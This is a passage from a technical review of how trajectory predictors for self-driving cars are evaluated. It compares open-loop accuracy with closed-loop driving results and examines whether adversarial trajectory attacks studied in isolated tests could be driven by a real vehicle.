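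Even real perception output is flawed as training data, because the perception software has usually been trained on the same scenes and makes fewer errors there than on new roads. MapTR, a system that draws maps from sensor data, scored 94.7 on its training scenes and 62.8 on new ones. Engineers could reduce the problem by recording output only on scenes the perception software was not trained on.

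### Modelling or replaying the errors

A statistical model of perception errors is a compromise between random noise and real tracker output. To build one, engineers would run the car's perception software on labelled recordings and note every missed object, misplaced position, swapped identity and wrong class. They would then estimate how likely each error is, given factors such as the distance to the object, whether something hides it, and whether perception made the same error in the previous frame. They would draw errors from the model and add them to curated tracks.

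Such a model has to include distance, because Xu and colleagues found that tracking and forecasting both get worse for objects farther from the car. This effect does not show up in a benchmark that centres each scene on the road user.

A tester with a model of this kind can produce thousands of versions of one scene, including rare combinations, without running any perception software. But to check the model, engineers would have to rank several predictors on both modelled errors and real tracks and see whether the rankings agree. Trabelsi and colleagues come closest to this. The track-free network did best both with artificial swaps at rates above 1% and with the real tracker. At swap rates above 2%, the hybrid clearly did better than the track-based network, but with the real tracker, the two were almost level.

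Replaying recorded tracker output avoids the question of whether the errors are realistic. Such a test still evaluates the predictor alone, so the reversals on real tracks are evidence against relying on curated inputs rather than against isolated testing. Wang and colleagues go further, arguing that prediction cannot be treated in isolation. In 2025 they were still calling for a benchmark that tests predictors under realistic conditions, including upstream detection and tracking errors.

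A replay is valid for only one version of the perception software, so engineers have to record again after each update. It is also an open-loop test, so it leaves out how braking or changing lanes would alter what the car sees.

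## Whether better forecasts make the car drive better

Even when a predictor receives perfect inputs, a lower displacement error doesn't guarantee better driving. One reason is that displacement error ignores the direction of the error, which affects the planner's decisions.

Suppose another car is driving alongside the self-driving car in the next lane. The centres of the two cars are 3.7 metres apart and each car is 1.8 metres wide, so the gap between them is 1.9 metres. Engineers have set the planner to keep at least 1 metre of clearance. Each forecast below is wrong by 1 metre:

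| What the other car does | Forecast position | True gap | Forecast gap | Effect on the self-driving car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its lane | 1 m too close | 1.9 m | 0.9 m | Brakes or swerves for no reason |
| Keeps its lane | 1 m too far away | 1.9 m | 2.9 m | None |
| Keeps its lane | 1 m too far forward | 1.9 m | 1.9 m | None |
| Drifts 1 m closer | Keeps its lane | 0.9 m | 1.9 m | Fails to react |

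Testing the predictor alone by displacement error gives all four forecasts the same score, even though two are harmless, one makes the ride worse, and the missed drift could contribute to a crash. If a new predictor cuts the average error by 10 centimetres, it may have removed only harmless errors. Wang and colleagues therefore warn that a better predictor doesn't necessarily improve the whole system. To find out how often it does, researchers have to run several predictors in the same simulated car.

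### Six networks, two planners and fifty scenes

Less than 15 centimetres of error separates the top 100 entries on the public Argoverse 2 benchmark, although the models differ in size by millions of parameters (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025). In *Closing the Loop*, they tested whether such small differences affect driving. They connected UniTraj, which converts driving datasets to a common format for training predictors, to the nuPlan simulator, where a planner drives the car using the forecasts.

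They used three neural networks and built a smaller version of each. MTR-Mini has 9.3 million parameters, 86% fewer than MTR's 65.2 million. Wayformer-Mini has 74% fewer than Wayformer, and AutoBot-Mini has about half as many as AutoBot. They also tested kinematic predictors, which extend a road user's current motion without accounting for the road, and an oracle, which gives the planner the recorded future to show how well it drives with perfect forecasts.

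The researchers trained the networks on four other datasets, so nuPlan's recordings were new to them. They paired each predictor with two planners:

- **MPCC** uses only the most probable forecast for each road user. In the left-turn example, it would plan around the oncoming car going straight on, which had a probability of 60%.
- **RBMPCC** prepares separate plans for several possible futures, but all of these plans begin with the same few moments of driving. The car can therefore wait to see whether the oncoming driver turns before it commits to one plan.

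Most recorded driving involves little interaction, so Bouzidi and colleagues looked for scenes in which the self-driving car and another road user would reach the same spot at nearly the same time. At each moment $t$, dividing each one's distance to that spot by its speed gives the times $\tau_1(t)$ and $\tau_2(t)$ that they would need to get there. The measure is the smallest difference between these times:

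$$\Delta\text{TTCP}_{\min}=\min_t\,\lvert\tau_1(t)-\tau_2(t)\rvert$$

A car 30 metres away travelling at 10 metres per second would arrive in 3 seconds, and a cyclist 8 metres away travelling at 4 metres per second would arrive in 2 seconds, a difference of 1 second. The researchers chose 50 scenes, each 15 seconds long, in which this difference was 3 seconds or less.

nuPlan's score runs from 0 to 1 and combines progress, comfort and time to collision. A scene scores 0 if the car causes a collision or leaves the drivable area. The table gives the main results. For the kinematic predictors, the first figure is for a single constant-velocity forecast and the second for a version with six forecasts.

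| Predictor | minADE on recordings (m) | minADE in simulation (m) | Instability of forecasts | MPCC score | MPCC collisions (of 50) | RBMPCC score | RBMPCC collisions (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.746 | 6 | 0.881 | 1 |
| MTR | 0.60 | 0.94 | 2.61 | 0.697 | 6 | 0.818 | 4 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 | 0.98 | 2.82 | 0.697 | 8 | 0.850 | 1 |
| Wayformer | 0.50 | 0.87 | 3.18 | 0.654 | 7 | 0.837 | 3 |
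| Wayformer-Mini | 0.53 | 0.88 | 2.70 | 0.693 | 5 | 0.836 | 2 |
| AutoBot | 0.60 | 1.07 | 5.46 | 0.585 | 7 | 0.790 | 4 |
| AutoBot-Mini | 1.20 | 1.18 | 6.13 | 0.580 | 7 | 0.805 | 2 |
| Kinematic | 3.89 / 2.23 | 2.93 / 1.52 | 1.08 / 1.04 | 0.697 | 9 | 0.748 | 2 |

MTR-Mini ranked fifth of the six networks on recordings, but it drove best with RBMPCC. Bouzidi and colleagues conclude that its smaller size does not worsen its driving and that it consistently outperforms the full MTR. "Consistently" is too strong, because the two networks tied when used with MPCC, and MTR-Mini caused two more collisions there.

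MTR-Mini's lead with RBMPCC is also small. Each scene contributes at most 0.02 to the average score, so the lead of 0.032 is less than two scenes can contribute. MTR caused three more collisions than MTR-Mini. If exactly three scenes had a collision with only one of the two networks, the same network would have all three collisions a quarter of the time by chance, just as three coin tosses can all land the same way. The results do support the weaker claim that a much smaller network can drive about as well.

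The choice of planner affected the score more than the choice of forecasting network. Switching from MPCC to RBMPCC raised each network's score by 0.12 to 0.23, while the best and worst networks with RBMPCC were only 0.06 apart. MPCC caused six collisions even with perfect forecasts.

Accuracy still mattered when the differences were large. With RBMPCC, the car drove worst using the kinematic predictors, better using the two AutoBots, and best using the four more accurate networks. Bouzidi and colleagues found that driving with this planner remained good until the average error in simulation reached about 1.3 metres. With MPCC, better accuracy did not clearly improve driving.

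RBMPCC was safer but slower. With the networks' forecasts, the car averaged 8.1 to 8.4 metres per second under RBMPCC, compared with 8.9 to 9.6 under MPCC. *Rectify, Don't Regret* describes the same trade-off, in which a planner can compensate for forecast errors by keeping wide safety margins, but the car then drives less efficiently. A tester who counts only collisions could therefore miss part of the benefit of better forecasts.

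### Forecasts that keep changing

The "instability" column measures how much a forecast changes from one moment to the next. Bouzidi and colleagues compare two forecasts, made one time step apart, of where a road user will be at the same future moment. They divide the distance between the two positions by the road user's speed $v$:

$$TC=\frac{\left|\hat{x}_{t|N}-\hat{x}_{t+1|N-1}\right|}{v_t}$$

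Here $\hat{x}_{t|N}$ is the position that the predictor forecasts at time $t$ for $N$ steps later. If a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and its forecast endpoint jumps sideways by one lane (3.7 metres), the value is 0.37.

With MPCC, the predictors' scores follow this column closely. The steadiest predictors scored about 0.70, Wayformer 0.654 and the two AutoBots below 0.59. The crude kinematic forecasts matched the best networks' score but led to the most collisions. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that AutoBot gives similar probabilities to several futures, so the most probable one keeps changing, and MPCC keeps changing its plan. RBMPCC plans for several futures at once and is less affected when their probability ranking changes.

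The explanation is plausible, but it rests mostly on the two AutoBots, which also had the worst scores for the probabilities they assigned, so the experiment can't separate the effect of instability from that of poor probabilities. Testers could find much of this instability without a planner by running the predictor on successive frames of a recording, but most benchmarks require only one forecast per scene.

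### Errors that depend on what the car does

*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) offers a different explanation for the weak link between forecast accuracy and driving quality. A forecast affects what the self-driving car does, which affects what other drivers do next. In the left-turn example, whether the oncoming driver turns or waits may depend on whether the self-driving car brakes, but a recording contains only one of these outcomes. Tran and colleagues call the resulting difference between recorded and real traffic the dynamics gap.

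They tested eight predictors, from constant velocity to neural networks that use maps, in a simulator called SUMMIT. The predictors were trained on data from the same simulator, so different roads or driving styles could not explain a difference between results on recorded data and results in simulation. They again used two planners. RVO chooses a speed that avoids collisions in the near future, and DESPOT searches through many possible futures. The driving score combined speed, smoothness and how often the car came within 1 metre of another road user.

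ADE on the recordings had no significant relationship with the driving score. With DESPOT, predictors with larger errors even tended to drive better. ADE measured while the car was driving had a much stronger relationship with the score. The researchers estimated how far each of four factors moved the correlation towards a perfect one:

| Factor taken into account | Change with RVO | Change with DESPOT |
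|---|---|---|
| Other road users' reactions (dynamics gap) | 0.77 | 1.16 |
| Several futures per road user | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Only road users who could affect the plan | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Missing observations | −0.22 | 0.16 |
| Total distance to close | 1.00 | 1.65 |

Tran and colleagues conclude that the dynamics gap accounts for 77.0% of the mismatch with RVO and 70.3% with DESPOT. The four effects they measure overlap, so the percentages add up to more than 100% in both cases. With RVO, scoring several futures reduced the mismatch by 70% without any simulation.

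With DESPOT, the correlation went from +0.65 on recordings to −0.51 in simulation, where −1 would be perfect. This is weak evidence, because with only eight predictors a correlation has to be about 0.7 in size to be unlikely to arise by chance. Better driving may also cause better forecasts, since a car that drives smoothly may meet calmer traffic, which is easier to forecast.

The dynamics gap can't explain the results of Bouzidi and colleagues. Their simulated traffic followed its recorded paths whatever the self-driving car did, and the networks ranked almost the same by error in simulation as on recordings, with only AutoBot and MTR-Mini swapping places. Forecast accuracy was weakly linked to driving in that experiment because of how the planners used the forecasts. There are therefore at least two reasons why accuracy on recordings may not carry over to driving.

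The two studies also disagree about stability. Tran and colleagues found only a weak relationship between how stable forecasts were and how well the car drove. This may be because RVO plans only a short way ahead, so changes to the later part of a forecast hardly affect it, and because DESPOT, like RBMPCC, accounts for several possible futures.

Tran and colleagues did find that computing time matters. DESPOT uses many forecasts for each decision, so a slow predictor leaves it less time to search. The researchers gave it three time limits, from real time to 30 times as long:

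| Predictor | Time per forecast | Driving score, real time | Driving score, 10 times as long | Driving score, 30 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 0.001 s | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| LSTM | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| K-nearest neighbours | 0.224 s | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |

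In real time, the car drove much better with constant-velocity forecasts than with those from HiVT, a neural network that accounts for the map and other road users. The difference almost disappeared when the system had 30 times as long to compute. Faster computers would therefore change the ranking, as would a planner that needs only one forecast per decision. Displacement error doesn't include computing time, but it is easy to measure in an isolated test.

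### Evidence that accuracy does carry over

Researchers at Waymo reached a more favourable conclusion about open-loop scores. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained networks of a single design on up to 447,000 hours of driving, varying the amount of computing used for training more than a hundredfold. The networks jointly forecast the motion of eight road users over the next 11 seconds, and their displacement errors fell as the computing increased.

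The researchers then briefly retrained each network to plan the self-driving car's own path along a given route. They tested it in 30-second simulations that mixed replayed road users with learned ones that could react. A drive failed if the car caused a collision, or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver. They also adjusted the networks to be about equally assertive. Failures fell steadily as training compute increased, and the researchers concluded that open-loop performance "can serve as a good proxy" for closed-loop performance.

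Baniodeh and colleagues cite Bouzidi and colleagues among the studies that found otherwise, and argue that those studies compared models that differed in several ways at once, such as design, size and training objective. This is a fair criticism of comparing Wayformer with AutoBot, but it applies less to MTR and MTR-Mini, which share a design. For that pair, the training data is a likelier reason for the disagreement. Waymo's researchers increased the data along with the size of the network, while Bouzidi and colleagues kept the data the same and suspect that their larger networks overfitted.

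The Waymo result is limited evidence about predictors. The network planned the car's path itself, so the test could not show whether a separate planner would make good use of its forecasts. Two of the three kinds of failure are departures from the human's progress, and the network learned to imitate human driving. A trend over a hundredfold increase in computing doesn't show whether a 5-centimetre lead on a benchmark makes the car drive better. Bouzidi and colleagues found that large differences in accuracy matter with RBMPCC, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

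*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published scores for complete driving methods on NAVSIM and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark. For the eight methods with full results, the two benchmarks' rankings had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings. NAVSIM scores a planned path on what would result from it, such as collisions and progress, rather than on its distance from a human's path (displacement error). This suggests that when open-loop scores fail to predict closed-loop driving, the cause may be the use of displacement error more than open-loop testing itself.

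But the study tested planned paths rather than forecasts. NAVSIM's progress measure had a correlation of 0.83 with closed-loop success. Its collision measure had a correlation of only 0.45, which could easily arise by chance with just eight methods. Very cautious methods ranked high on NAVSIM but lost points in closed loop for driving slowly or running out of time.

### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

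If displacement error is the problem, a tester could keep the isolated test and change the score. Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, do this in three steps. They learn a planning cost from recordings of human driving, which is a number that rises when a path leaves its lane, needs harsh control or comes close to others. They then compute how sharply the cost changes when a road user's forecast position shifts. Finally, they multiply each road user's error by a weight based on this sensitivity. For ADE, with one of their weighting rules, the score is:

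$$\text{piADE}=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\bigl(1+\max(0,\;g_a-g_a^{\text{true}})\bigr)\,\text{ADE}_a$$

$A$ is the set of road users, $g_a$ is the sensitivity at the forecast position of road user $a$, and $g_a^{\text{true}}$ is the sensitivity at its true position.

In the clearance example, suppose the cost of the neighbouring car is $1/\text{gap}$, so the sensitivity to its sideways position is $1/\text{gap}^2$. At the true gap of 1.9 metres, the sensitivity is 0.28. The forecast that puts the car 1 metre too close has a gap of 0.9 metres and a sensitivity of 1.23, so its error is weighted by 1 + 1.23 − 0.28 = 1.95 and counts as 1.95 metres. The forecast that puts the car 1 metre too far forward leaves the gap at 1.9 metres, so its error still counts as 1 metre.

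Ivanovic and Pavone give a similar example from a simulated head-on encounter. Two forecasts had the same ADE, but one veered into the self-driving car's path and the other away from it. The sensitivities were 0.90 and 0.21, compared with 0.57 for the true path. By the formula, the weights are 1.33 and 1, so the error of the veering forecast counts a third more. (The paper gives the difference as 25%, which is correct as a share of the larger score.)

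However, the rule has a serious flaw: it gives no extra weight to the most dangerous of the four errors, in which the neighbour drifts 1 metre closer and the forecast misses it. The sensitivity is 0.28 at the forecast position and 1.23 at the true one, so the difference is negative and the weight stays at 1. Using the absolute difference would raise the weight to 1.95. The other weighting rules that Ivanovic and Pavone suggest also use the sensitivity at the forecast position, so a forecast that wrongly places a dangerous car out of the way lowers the weight of its own error.

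It is also unclear whether such scores restore the correlation with driving performance. Ivanovic and Pavone describe theirs as a better estimate of closed-loop performance, but they didn't rank competing predictors by how well a car drove with them. On nuScenes, they found that Trajectron++ was most accurate for the vehicles that mattered most to the plan. That is reassuring about Trajectron++ but doesn't validate the score. In the closest test, by Tran and colleagues, counting only the road users who could affect the plan closed just 17% of the gap to a perfect correlation when the planner was RVO and 12% when it was DESPOT. This method is cruder than weighting, so better weights might achieve more.

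Ivanovic and Pavone avoid using any particular planner, because engineers use different ones and a planner may work better with predictors that produce a certain kind of output. But Bouzidi and colleagues' results suggest that the best predictor depends on the planner. Wayformer scored 0.043 lower than MTR with MPCC and 0.019 higher with RBMPCC. These differences are small, but if they are real, no single score can rank the two correctly for both planners.

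*Measuring What Matters* (2025) instead fixes the planner and looks for a score that identifies the predictor with which that planner drives best. Its score, ED-Eva, combines the accuracy and diversity of the forecasts in a way that depends on the scene. Diversity helps a planner like RBMPCC but not one like MPCC, so engineers who change the planner would have to check the score again, as they would the pass mark in the pedestrian example.

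### Traffic that doesn't react

Closed-loop scores also depend on how the simulated traffic behaves. Bouzidi and colleagues replayed every road user's recorded path so that all predictors would face the same traffic. This also made the oracle possible, since the future is fixed only if nobody reacts to the self-driving car. But if a false alarm from the predictor makes the car brake for no reason, the car behind keeps following its recorded path and may hit it. If the scoring rules treat the collision as the other car's fault, the false alarm lowers the predictor's score very little, although braking of this kind led to real collisions for Zoox.

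nuPlan also offers reactive traffic, which *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes. Vehicles follow the centre of their lane and adjust their speed by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula based on the desired speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead. Pedestrians and cyclists don't react, because the developers considered their behaviour too uncooperative to model. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, point out that IDM vehicles can't react to cars in adjacent lanes. The neighbour in the clearance example would therefore never make room or move away. They argue that such passive traffic can hide a planner's weaknesses and bias rankings.

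Scores can change considerably between replayed and reactive traffic. In *CaRL* (2025), the recorded human drive scored 93.5 out of 100 in replayed traffic and 80.3 in reactive IDM traffic, across 1,118 simulations. The human's path was the same in both, so the 13-point drop comes from simulated drivers doing things the real ones had not. A learned planner called Diffusion Planner fell from 90 to 83, while PDM-Closed, which follows hand-written rules, scored above 92 in both. With RBMPCC, Bouzidi and colleagues' networks were only 6 points apart on the same scale, so their ranking could easily change in reactive traffic, though their scenes were different and more difficult.

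*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced IDM with a neural network, trained on real traffic, that controls the road users most likely to interact with the self-driving car. On their measure of path variety, it scored 0.987, compared with 0.841 for IDM and 0.988 for the recordings. Collisions between the simulated traffic and the car fell from 2.33% with IDM to 1.45%, close to the 1.53% in replayed traffic. Peng and colleagues report that the new traffic shows the strengths of learned planners, which IDM tends to penalise. These averages don't show whether the simulated drivers respond realistically to unusual behaviour, such as a car braking hard for a pedestrian who isn't there.

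Tran and colleagues' simulator had reactive traffic, but like Bouzidi and colleagues, they gave the predictors clean positions rather than the output of a real perception system. This probably makes the kinematic predictors look better than they would with real perception. Constant velocity did well in both studies, but its forecasts depend on the speed it receives, which small position errors can badly distort.

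## Whether a real vehicle could drive the attacks found in isolated tests

A predictor that is accurate enough for ordinary traffic may still fail when another driver sets out to mislead it. Zhang and colleagues more than doubled the average forecast error by altering a nearby car's past positions by at most 1 metre. This attack is a danger on the road only if someone could drive the altered path. A program that only moves points on a map can shift a car half a metre sideways between two measurements, which a real car can't do.

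### How a search finds the worst trajectory

To compute an adversarial trajectory, a tester chooses a recorded scene, a score to make worse and a set of allowed changes. A program then looks for the allowed change that does the most damage. The usual method is projected gradient descent. If the score is the displacement error, it works like this:

1. Run the predictor on the recorded track and measure the error of its forecast.
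2. Compute the gradient of the error with respect to the past positions.
3. Shift every position a small step in the direction that raises the error.
4. If the shifts now break the limits, replace them with the nearest shifts that respect them. This is the projection.
5. Repeat with the altered track, for example 100 times.

If $\delta$ stands for the shifts, $L$ for the forecast error, $\alpha$ for the step size and $C$ for the allowed set, each round computes:

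$$\delta \leftarrow \text{Proj}_C\bigl(\delta+\alpha\,\nabla_\delta L(\delta)\bigr)$$

Take a simple predictor that works out a car's speed from its last two positions, 0.1 seconds apart, and assumes that the car will keep that speed for 1.2 seconds. The car is driving straight ahead at 10 metres per second. If $y_0$ is its present sideways position and $y_{-1}$ the one before, the forecast sideways position is:

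$$\hat{y}=y_0+12\,(y_0-y_{-1})=13\,y_0-12\,y_{-1}$$

The gradient is 13 for the current position and −12 for the previous one. The search therefore pushes the current position to the left and the previous one to the right until both reach the limit. With a limit of 0.2 metres, the forecast moves 13 × 0.2 + 12 × 0.2 = 5 metres to the left, more than a lane's width.

To drive this path, the car would have to move right at 2 metres per second and then, 0.1 seconds later, left at 4 metres per second. This would require an acceleration of 60 m/s², but tyres on a dry road provide about 10 m/s² at most.

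### Limiting positions or limiting steering and pedals

A limit on positions alone permits such paths because it ignores time. If the search moves one position by $\delta$ and leaves its neighbours where they were, the car needs an acceleration of:

$$a=\frac{2\delta}{\Delta t^2}$$

Shifting a position by 0.2 metres requires an acceleration of 40 m/s² when positions are 0.1 seconds apart, but only 1.6 m/s² when they are 0.5 seconds apart. The same limit on the size of a shift can therefore be realistic for one dataset and allow movements no real vehicle could make in another.

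The alternative is to search over what a driver controls. *AdvDO* did this first among the attacks discussed here, and Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) extended the method to datasets that record only positions. Their vehicle model has two control inputs: the acceleration $a$ and the curvature $\kappa$, which is 1 divided by the radius of the turn. If the car has speed $v$, heading $\theta$ and position $(x, y)$, its state one time step later is:

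$$v'=v+a\,\Delta t,\qquad \theta'=\theta+v\,\kappa\,\Delta t$$

$$x'=x+v'\cos\theta'\,\Delta t,\qquad y'=y+v'\sin\theta'\,\Delta t$$

Schumann and colleagues first run a vehicle model backwards to work out which control inputs would produce the recorded path. The search then alters those inputs, and the model turns them into a new path. The search can change the acceleration by at most 2 m/s² and the curvature by at most 0.05 per metre. The total curvature can't exceed 0.2 per metre, which is a turn with a 5-metre radius, and the total acceleration must stay within the range found in the dataset.

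Under these limits, a change of 2 m/s² for one time step of 0.1 seconds moves the car's next position by only 2 centimetres. Larger shifts have to build up over several steps. In the constant-speed example, the car could swing 0.2 metres right and then steer back left, reaching a sideways speed of nearly 2 metres per second when it is 0.2 metres left of its original line. The attack would still work, but it would move the forecast by about 2.3 metres instead of 5.

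### Futures that the altered car can't reach

An attack can be unrealistic even if a real car could drive the altered past. Testers usually score the forecast against the car's recorded future, which followed from the original past, and the car may be unable to continue into that future from the altered one.

Suppose a driver enters a tight left turn with a 5-metre radius at 5.5 metres per second. The turn needs a sideways acceleration of $v^2/r$, or about 6 m/s². If the search adds 1.5 m/s² of acceleration during the second before the turn, the car arrives at 7 metres per second, 0.75 metres ahead of its recorded position, and the same turn would need 9.8 m/s². The driver would probably have to turn more widely or give up the turn. If the predictor forecasts a wider turn because of the higher speed, the forecast is right for the altered car, but the test counts the difference from the recorded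 turn as an error and reports a successful attack.

Schumann and colleagues deal with this by altering the future control inputs as well. The search must find a complete path, past and future, in which the future stays within 0.9 metres of the original route. They chose 0.9 metres because a car 1.7 metres wide in the centre of a 3.5-metre lane can move that far sideways without leaving it. To enforce the limit, they add a penalty for each position at distance $d$ from the original:

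$$-\ln(0.9-d)$$

The penalty is about 0.1 when $d$ is zero, 2.3 when $d$ is 0.8 metres, and infinite when $d$ reaches 0.9 metres. For past positions, $d$ is the distance from where the car was at the same moment. For future positions, $d$ is the distance from the nearest point of the original route, so the car can make the same turn slightly earlier or later.

This repair is imperfect because the researchers still measure the error against the original future trajectory, not the altered one. If the altered car would finish its turn slightly late and the predictor forecasts exactly that, the delay still counts as an error.

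### The same attack on 1,024 left turns

Schumann and colleagues compared the methods on L-GAP, a left-turn dataset from a driving simulator. Sixteen people made 1,024 left turns, either in front of or behind an oncoming car that always went straight at constant speed. The researchers treated the oncoming car as the self-driving car and used Trajectron++ to forecast the turning car's path. They also trained the model on nuScenes, because drivers in L-GAP only turn or wait.

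The predictor received 1.2 seconds of past motion and forecast the next 1.2 seconds. The researchers chose the moment at which the self-driving car could only just stop before the junction. They averaged the error over 100 forecasts per scene instead of scoring only the best one. The table gives these averages for the attacks with the same-moment limit on past positions. The search objective was to maximise the ADE in every column except the third, which shows the ADE that resulted from a search to maximise the FDE.

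| What the search could alter | ADE, search for highest ADE (m) | ADE, search for highest FDE (m) | Largest shift of a past position (m) | Average acceleration (m/s²) | Average curvature (per m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.115 | 0.115 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.006 |
| Positions | 4.045 | 3.983 | 0.770 | 53.4 | 20.9 |
| Positions, with Zhang and colleagues' limits | 3.073 | 2.283 | 0.714 | 49.4 | 20.1 |
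| Control inputs | 1.030 | 1.059 | 0.841 | 1.7 | 0.006 |
| Control inputs, with a limit on the future path | 0.250 | 0.581 | 0.150 | 0.9 | 0.005 |

When the search altered positions, the average acceleration was more than five times that of gravity. It exceeded 30 m/s² in every version of the two position-based attacks, including those with other goals. These accelerations alone are too high for a real car. The average curvature corresponds to a turning radius of 5 centimetres, though part of that figure may come from cars that were almost standing still, since a 60-degree change of direction within 5 centimetres gives the same curvature.

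Limiting the control inputs removed about three quarters of the increase in error, and limiting the future path removed most of the rest. On these left turns, a car that someone could drive moved the forecasts by far less than the 4 metres found with the first attack. An engineer who relied on that attack would have overestimated how much a small deception could move the forecasts.

The 0.250-metre figure understates the remaining weakness. Under the same limits, the search for the highest FDE produced an ADE of 0.581 metres, so the search for the highest ADE had not found the worst case. An attack shows only that the worst possible error is at least as large as the one it found, so a weak search can make a predictor look robust. Schumann and colleagues call for more effective searches that respect the same limits. The forecasts were also only 1.2 seconds long, which left errors little time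 to grow.

The limit on the future path probably weakened the attack because it also restricted the last part of the past path. The car's present position and speed determine which paths it can still take, and predictors depend on them most. In *Hacking Predictors Means Hacking Cars*, Gibson, Babazadeh and colleagues (2024) analysed Trajectron++ and AgentFormer and found that almost all of their sensitivity was to the most recent position and velocity.

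Zhang and colleagues tried to keep their paths drivable by shrinking the shifts until speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration were all within three standard deviations of the dataset's average. Schumann and colleagues suspect that this failed on L-GAP because the dataset contains several collisions, whose extreme values widened the limits.

The time step may also have contributed. Positions are 0.1 seconds apart in L-GAP, compared with 0.2 or 0.5 seconds in Zhang and colleagues' datasets. At 0.5 seconds, moving a single position by a metre requires an acceleration of 8 m/s², which is hard braking but possible. Zhang and colleagues also checked by hand that their limits were reasonable. The L-GAP result is a strong reason to recheck their errors, but it doesn't show that their paths were impossible too.

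### Collisions that the forecasts missed

Schumann and colleagues also tried two attacks that involve collisions. A false positive attack tries to make the predictor forecast a collision that won't happen, so that the self-driving car brakes for no reason. It hardly raised the share of forecasts that included a collision, from 1.5% on unaltered tracks to about 2% with altered control inputs.

To hide a real collision, a false negative attack searches for a future path that hits the self-driving car and a past path that leaves the forecast almost the same as for the original, harmless turn. With every method, at least 70% of the resulting paths ended in a collision, and 72% did when the search altered control inputs. Only about 2% of the forecasts included a collision. With altered control inputs, the largest shift in a past position averaged 5 to 7 centimetres.

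Schumann and colleagues regard this as the more dangerous attack because the self-driving car has at most 1.2 seconds left to react. But it is doubtful how much of the result comes from a weakness in the predictor. The turning car drove almost normally until the moment of the forecast and then changed course. The search limited its future control inputs in these runs, but the researchers report no limit on how far its future path could stray from the original.

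This past differs from the original by a few centimetres, so no predictor could reliably tell them apart, even though they lead to different futures. A predictor that put most of its probability on a collision would have been wrong about nearly all of the recorded turns. Judging whether 2% was too low would require knowing how often drivers swerve like this. A driver who wants to hit another car can also do so without preparing a deceptive past, so showing what the deception adds would require comparing these paths with equally sudden swerves that follow an unaltered past.

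The test also had no planner. The self-driving car followed its recorded path at constant speed, and the researchers counted a collision when the outlines of the two cars overlapped. A real car would update its forecast many times during those 1.2 seconds. At 10 metres per second, it would be 12 metres from the point of impact when the other driver swerved. If the forecast changed 0.3 seconds later, 9 metres would remain, and a full stop at 7 m/s² takes about 7 metres once the brakes are fully on. The car might stop, slow down enough to let the other car pass, or crash, depending on its brakes and planner. The test shows that one forecast gave no warning, but not how many of the collisions would have happened if the car had been able to react.

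### Later tests with other predictors

The preprint covers one predictor and one manoeuvre, with drivers in a simulator. The search for attacks also needed the predictor's gradients, which an attacker on the road would rarely have. In the abstract of the journal version, *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2026), Schumann and colleagues report significant increases in errors and collision rates for two predictors on several datasets.

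The same research group used this attack in its tests of randomized smoothing, where the unsmoothed Trajectron++ was off by almost 5 metres on rounD with a position limit of only 0.25 metres. Drivable attacks can therefore cause large errors. Errors grew less on L-GAP, though ADAPT's rose from 1.169 to 2.952 metres with a limit of 1 metre.

The path found by the attack's search seems to have caused most of the error of almost 5 metres. Converting the recorded tracks into control inputs and back seems unlikely to explain it. Schumann and colleagues also made that conversion when they smoothed forecasts with random control noise, and the error was 0.533 metres with the smallest amount of noise and no attack. Feasible attacks can therefore expose a severe weakness, and the modest result on L-GAP doesn't carry over to roundabouts.

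Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025), in *STEP*, attacked three predictors on rounD and also ran a fourth, FJMP, on the altered tracks. They could not attack FJMP directly because its preprocessing blocks the gradients. The table shows the minADE, with six futures allowed, for versions trained only on rounD:

| Predictor | Original tracks (m) | Attack on ADAPT, 0.25 m limit | Attack on ADAPT, 1 m limit | Attack on AutoBot, 0.25 m limit | Attack on AutoBot, 1 m limit |
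|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 1.735 | 1.821 | 2.319 | 1.620 | 1.794 |
| FJMP | 2.022 | 12.598 | 12.519 | 12.620 | 12.574 |
| AutoBot | 1.646 | 14.478 | 14.494 | 14.477 | 14.494 |
| Wayformer | 1.359 | 10.206 | 10.309 | 10.190 | 10.163 |

Wayformer was the most accurate predictor on the original tracks, but ADAPT was by far the most accurate on the altered ones, which the researchers attribute to its design. They also conclude that an attacker may not need access to a car's predictor, since tracks computed against one predictor misled others just as much. Zhang and colleagues had similarly found that 90% of the altered paths they transferred between predictors raised the error.

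An attack on AutoBot should increase AutoBot's error more than an attack on ADAPT does, and a larger limit should allow larger errors. ADAPT's own results follow this pattern, but AutoBot's error was about 14.5 metres whichever predictor the researchers attacked and whatever the limit. AutoBot seems to have been reacting to something that all the altered tracks had in common, rather than to attacks tailored to it. The researchers mention that their method smooths the tracks, which may be why ADAPT sometimes improved. Running the predictors on tracks that had gone through the same processing without any search would show whether the processing caused the errors, but the published results compare the attacks only with the original tracks.

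### What a fair limit depends on

One argument for whole-system tests is that a good driving simulator makes impossible paths much harder to overlook. The simulated attacking car has wheels, mass and a steering limit, so it can't follow a path that requires an acceleration of 50 m/s². An isolated test allows such paths unless the tester adds physical limits. Schumann and colleagues argue that much of the damage in earlier work probably came from inputs that no vehicle could produce. If so, isolated tests exaggerated how vulnerable predictors are to other drivers.

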